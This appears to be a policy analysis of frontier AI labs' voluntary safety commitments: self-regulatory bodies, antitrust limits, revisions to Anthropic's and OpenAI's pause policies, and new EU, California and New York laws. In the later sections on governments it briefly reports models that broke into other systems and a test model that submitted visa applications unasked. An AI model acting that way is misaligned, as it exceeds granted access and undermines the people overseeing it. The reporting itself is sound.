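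FINRA is a discouraging model in some ways. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". A consultancy that works on securities lawsuits identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label, and found that FINRA had applied it to none in the first year.

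Yet FINRA is much stronger than the planned AI body would be. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A developer that left a private standards authority could keep selling its models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. The September plan, as reported, has no such roadmap.

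Smaller companies have a different worry, that the rules will restrict the wrong developers. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez said the dispute was about who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not whether AI needs them. Cohere has its own reasons to resist common standards, since it competes with all three companies and has one of the thinnest safety frameworks among the Seoul signatories. But the objection has some merit. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be covered by the first round of assessments, and the founders would be writing rules that might later bind those developers.

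The choice of people could help to answer it. Names under discussion include Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluator METR, is also under discussion as a scientific adviser. She would bring expertise, but she would have a conflict of interest if the body went on to decide which evaluators were qualified. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised the broader question of who chooses the watchdogs. Under the reported plan, the companies being watched seem to choose them.

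### What competition law allows

Gomez's word "cartel" also has a legal meaning. When rivals agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, American courts rule the agreement illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. European law is broadly similar.

Good intentions are not a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Cooperation on a public problem does not always help the public, either. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

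The forms of coordination in this section carry very different risks:

| What rivals might do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of an attack or a biological threat | Low | Each company still sets its own prices and plans |
| Test each other's released models | Low | The results are public and help customers choose |
| Set common standards for tests and auditors | Moderate | The standards could shut out smaller rivals |
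| Jointly refuse to serve a suspected copier | Moderate to high | It could amount to a boycott |
| Share launch dates or plans for unreleased models | High | Each could relax once it knew the others' timing |
| Agree to delay launches or limit training | Highest | It restricts output and innovation directly |

Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, and pointed out that airlines have long worked together on safety. He is probably right that warnings and common tests don't require a waiver. The airline comparison is slightly too favourable to his case, because American airlines share much of their safety data through programmes in which their regulator takes part.

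Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want more legal certainty. They have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information on loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Congress gave companies similar protection in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. Bloomberg's April report on distillation supports the senators' case. It found that the three companies were sharing less than they might because they were unsure what the law allowed. The uncertainty had grown in December 2024, when the US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals. Even if Lehane reads the law correctly, a cautious lawyer can still stop a company from sending a useful warning.

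The proposed exemption would not cover the agreement that Amodei, Altman and Musk seemed to want in September, in which the leading developers would slow down together. The developers can lawfully ask the government to impose a slowdown, because American law protects petitions to the government even when competitors make them jointly. Federal supervision might also have made it lawful for the standards body that Hassabis first proposed to run a slowdown. In 1975 the Supreme Court let members of the New York Stock Exchange fix commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the rates. A private authority with no government oversight could not rely on that ruling if its members agreed to hold back their models.

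## Why some commitments held and others lapsed

The same developer has often kept one promise on time and let another lapse. The table below compares 11 commitments by the features that should matter according to theory and the experience of other industries. Two of the 11, on computing power and on outside evaluators, came from individual companies around the time of a joint statement.

| Commitment | How specific | Deadline | Who checked | Cost of a breach | What happened |
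|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar clause on corner-cutting (2017) | Vague | None | Nobody | Criticism | Too vague to judge |
| DeepMind's pledge on autonomous weapons (2018) | Specific | None | Nobody | Criticism, staff protest | No known breach |
| White House promises (2023) | Mixed | None | Researchers, afterwards | A low score | Average score of 53% |
| Government testing, Bletchley (2023) | Terms unpublished | None | UK institute | Criticism | Patchy at first, then regular with lapses |
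| OpenAI's 20% of computing power (2023) | Specific | Four years | Nobody outside | Resignations | Reportedly never delivered |
| Munich election accord (2024) | Mixed | The 2024 elections | A senator, the Brennan Center | Bad publicity | 12 of 27 answered the last request for a report |
| Seoul: publish a framework (2024) | Specific | February 2025 | Anyone | Criticism | 10 of 16 on time, counting a draft |
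| Seoul: halt if the risk is too high (2024) | Each company sets its own limit | None | Mostly the company | Criticism | 6 of 16 wrote the full rule down; four of those later weakened it |
| Admit outside evaluators (September 2026) | Specific | None | The evaluators | Evaluators could complain publicly | Anthropic and OpenAI began within about two months |
| Calls to slow down (September 2026) | Vague | None | Nobody | Criticism | Two companies reported delays in training |
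| White House accord (September 2026) | Specific steps | December and January | A federal task force | None announced | Not yet due |

### What the kept promises have in common

Companies were best at keeping promises with results outsiders could see, such as publishing a framework or giving an evaluator access to their systems. They were worse at keeping promises that were both expensive and hidden from outsiders, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power.

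The two Seoul promises make the fairest comparison because the same 16 companies accepted both on the same day. More of them kept the promise to publish, which had a deadline, than wrote down the promise to halt, which had none. But halting is also far more expensive than publishing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the cost.

The table also can't show whether penalties work, because none of these commitments carried any penalty beyond embarrassment. The evidence on penalties comes from other industries, such as chemicals, where the trade association never expelled anyone from Responsible Care.

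Eleven cases are too few for a firm causal claim. If each of the first four features is treated as yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, and most have no case. The same few companies also appear in nearly every row. Developers help write these texts, so they may accept deadlines mainly for things they already intend to do, in which case their intention would explain both the deadline and the follow-through.

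The cases are mainly useful for ruling out simple rules, such as "vague promises never matter". The September calls for a slower pace were vague, yet two companies then reported delays. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. On 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first major stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve security.

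This is better evidence of a slowdown than release dates are, but six weeks is a short delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. If investors reward caution, a company gains less by rushing than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. But one rise in the share price is weak evidence that they do, and investors may just have been relieved that the delay was short.

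### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made that delay nine months after it dropped a promise that might have required one. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The policy has changed many times since. Anthropic lists these revisions among others:

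| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the thieves that stricter security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
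| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

Some of the smaller changes made the policy easier to keep. After finishing a 2024 round of tests three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds, arguing that a rushed schedule produced worse tests. It also narrowed the security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed to meet it. Either change may have been sensible, but a company is unlikely to break a commitment that it can change just before having to meet it.

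Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Delays are now compulsory only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
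| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, with delays if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It said that tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, that the American government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective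 regulation.

Critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider all the labs' safety commitments worthless, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Defenders reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and warned that it might do so if rivals did not adopt similar safeguards. Critics answer that if the promise depended on rivals, Anthropic should have said so prominently from the start.

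The critics are right about how most readers understood the old promise. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before rivals had made it impossible to keep. However, it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always pass. It said it rejected that option because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

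Anthropic replaced much of its promise to stop with promises to disclose. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances must have outsiders review it. The board and the trust must approve any decision to go ahead that Anthropic justifies mainly by pointing to rivals' models. The revision also affects Anthropic's commitment in the joint statement at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did so.

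### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Until April 2025, it promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The revised policy allows the release of high-risk models with sufficient safeguards. It also contains the clause on careless rivals, "we may adjust our requirements" (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

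OpenAI reasons that a rival's release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so strict safeguards on its own model would achieve less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to announce the change and stay safer than the rival. Before making the change, OpenAI must also rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

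These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for high-risk models "super vague" and finds too little accountability. OpenAI's executives can also act without the advisory group that reviews safeguards, although OpenAI (2025) says a board committee can delay a release. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

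Another rule in the same framework was harder to keep in 2026. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of models with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. By August, GPT-6 Astra was close to that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later.

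This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the rule. It promised to halt development only until it had specified the safeguards, and it writes that specification itself. The added monitoring was also expensive, which suggests that the framework had some effect. But outsiders cannot tell whether development ever stopped, and the promise is much weaker than it sounds because the company can end a halt by finishing a document.

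### How one careless company can loosen every promise

Under clauses like OpenAI's, cuts to safeguards can spread from one company to another. Suppose two invented companies, Halden AI and Orrin, have safeguards that an expert would score at 80 and 70 out of 100. Both have promised to stay above any careless rival. A third invented company, Vesper, releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 30. Orrin confirms the release and cuts its own safeguards to 35. Halden then compares itself with Orrin and cuts to 40. The average score of the three companies has fallen from 60 to 35, although Halden and Orrin can each say they are safer than the rival they responded to.

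OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this. But each company measures only the risk that its own cut adds to a level the previous cut has already raised, so each increase can look small.

Anthropic's clause has a different weakness. The company has to match its competitors' safeguards, with delays if necessary, only if it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with a highly capable model is careful. If there are five such competitors and each is independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If Anthropic had only a 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each careful competitor, the chance of meeting the condition would fall to $(0.9 \times 0.7)^5$, or about 10%.

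The two companies also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic's compulsory delays apply only if there is evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is ahead, so without that evidence it doesn't have to delay. Better public information about safeguards would therefore strengthen Anthropic's conditional promises, and might make OpenAI's clause easier to use.

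Conditional promises can be reasonable. In an assurance game, an unconditional promise to be careful may not be believable, and the threat of relaxing safeguards can help keep rivals careful when they interact repeatedly. But the threat works only on a company that would lose something if it were carried out. If OpenAI weakened its protection against biological misuse, the public would bear most of the extra risk, and a careless rival might hardly notice.

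### From promises to law

A law can solve this problem by binding the careless company too. Three laws now require much of what developers had promised voluntarily.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can choose to sign its code of practice, published that July, as a way to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty, but it must still obey the Act. In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

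| Voluntary duty | EU AI Act, for companies using the code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Publish it and follow it | Much as in California |
| Report on each new model | To the AI Office before release | To the public by launch day | Much as in California |
| Warn of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
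| Outside evaluators | Usually required | Disclose any use of them | Much as in California |
| Halt if the risk is too high | Yes, by criteria the company sets | Only if the company's framework says so | No general ban on risky releases |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

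Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, as did xAI for Grok 4. Both delays would probably have been illegal if SB 53 had been in force.

The American laws mostly cover the promises that are easier to keep. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. The European code goes further, because its signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The European Commission may soon test its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

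SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so every demanding sentence is a legal risk. It may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. That may be a tidy way to deal with several laws at once, but it also means that breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break SB 53. (Anthropic replaced its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition and politics, and there is no public evidence that the law was a reason.)

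### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

A promise can also become enforceable without a law specific to AI. American law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long applied that ban to companies that break their own privacy policies. The FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their choices.

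FTC cases over broken promises usually end in a settlement in which the company accepts specific duties, often for 20 years. Violating those duties can be expensive. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The rule punishes companies for secretly dropping a practice they promised, but not for openly weakening the promise. Suppose Halden AI tells customers that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and then launches three models without such tests. Hospitals that chose Halden for this reason would have a plausible complaint. If Halden had said only that it "aims to support appropriate testing", they would find it much harder to bring a case. If it had announced in advance that the tests would stop, later customers would have no reason to feel misled.

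In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models.

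A subpoena demands information but does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing, and the reported subjects do not include the joint statements. But the inquiries could produce internal documents, which outside researchers lack, about whether the companies' safeguards matched their public descriptions. They could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, and company lawyers will probably prefer "may" to "will" in the next safety framework.

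### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as drafts of later laws. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind them helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe. Lawmakers could more easily require a safety framework once several companies had shown that they could write one. A company bound by its own promises also has a reason to ask governments to bind its rivals too. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a request from June 2026.

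Critics think pledges let politicians avoid legislating, and the events of September 2026 seem to support them. In the middle of the month, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could have asked for proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

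By 29 September, the day of the White House accord, those talks had stalled. The same day, Republican senators blocked a bill to require government review of AI models. It was one of two AI safety bills that Republicans kept from being fast-tracked that month, according to Lau and colleagues. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

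The timing weakens the claim that the accord stopped the legislation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the deadlock in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* before dawn in Washington, hours before the signing. Senators may have known that an accord was coming and waited for it, but they may just as well have failed to agree for their own reasons. The debate also continued after the accord, with three serious bills under discussion in early December.

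The longer record is mixed too. Three years after the first White House promises, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, but two large states and the EU had. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the pledges, so they can't have started it. Voluntary commitments seem to have helped lawmakers most with duties to publish and report, which companies had already shown they could perform. There is less evidence that promises to halt led to binding limits, at least in the United States. No one can know whether Congress would have acted sooner without any pledges, but American politicians had other reasons for delay, including competition with China.

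### Changes of government and pressure from staff

A pledge made to one government may not matter to the next. AI developers made their 2023 promises to the Biden administration, and its successor was unwilling to take them over. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Anthropic cited this "anti-regulatory political climate" when it explained why it had dropped its promise to pause. A body with staff and a budget is harder to abandon than a promise to a former leader. The institute that Rishi Sunak founded in Britain survived two changes of prime minister and still tests models.

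Incidents can also change a government's position. Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in early September 2026, but signed the accord later that month after companies disclosed that their models had broken into other systems. In October his task force told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that an Anthropic test in which a model submitted visa applications prompted the directive.

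Employees remain when governments change, and they know more than outside researchers. They can see whether a team receives its computing power or an executive overrules a test. They are also expensive to replace. But their protests don't always work. The one against Project Maven succeeded, while DeepMind employees' objections to military contracts in 2024 did not. Staff may have the most influence when a dispute becomes public and the company can give way without losing much.

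Companies can also reorganise the teams that would notice a breach. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report catastrophic risks, and Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. These channels help only if the policy still contains commitments that the company could breach.
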